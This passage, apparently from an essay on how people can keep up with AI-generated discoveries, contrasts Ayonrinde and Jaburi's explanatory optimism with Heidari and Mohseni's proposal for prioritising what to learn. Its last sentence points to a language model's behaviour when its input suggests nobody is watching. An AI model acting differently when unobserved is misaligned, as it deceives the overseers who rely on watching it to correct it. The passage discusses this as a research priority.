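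Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the outcome is avoidable if their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true, because people could then learn whatever machines discover. But people might still not have time to learn it all. Heidari and Mohseni expect that if AI produces findings faster than people can absorb them, people will understand a shrinking share of what they have verified. If account C is too long to read, people could at best choose which parts of it to learn. Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on. For a language model, that would probably mean starting with whatever determines how it behaves when its input suggests that nobody is watching.
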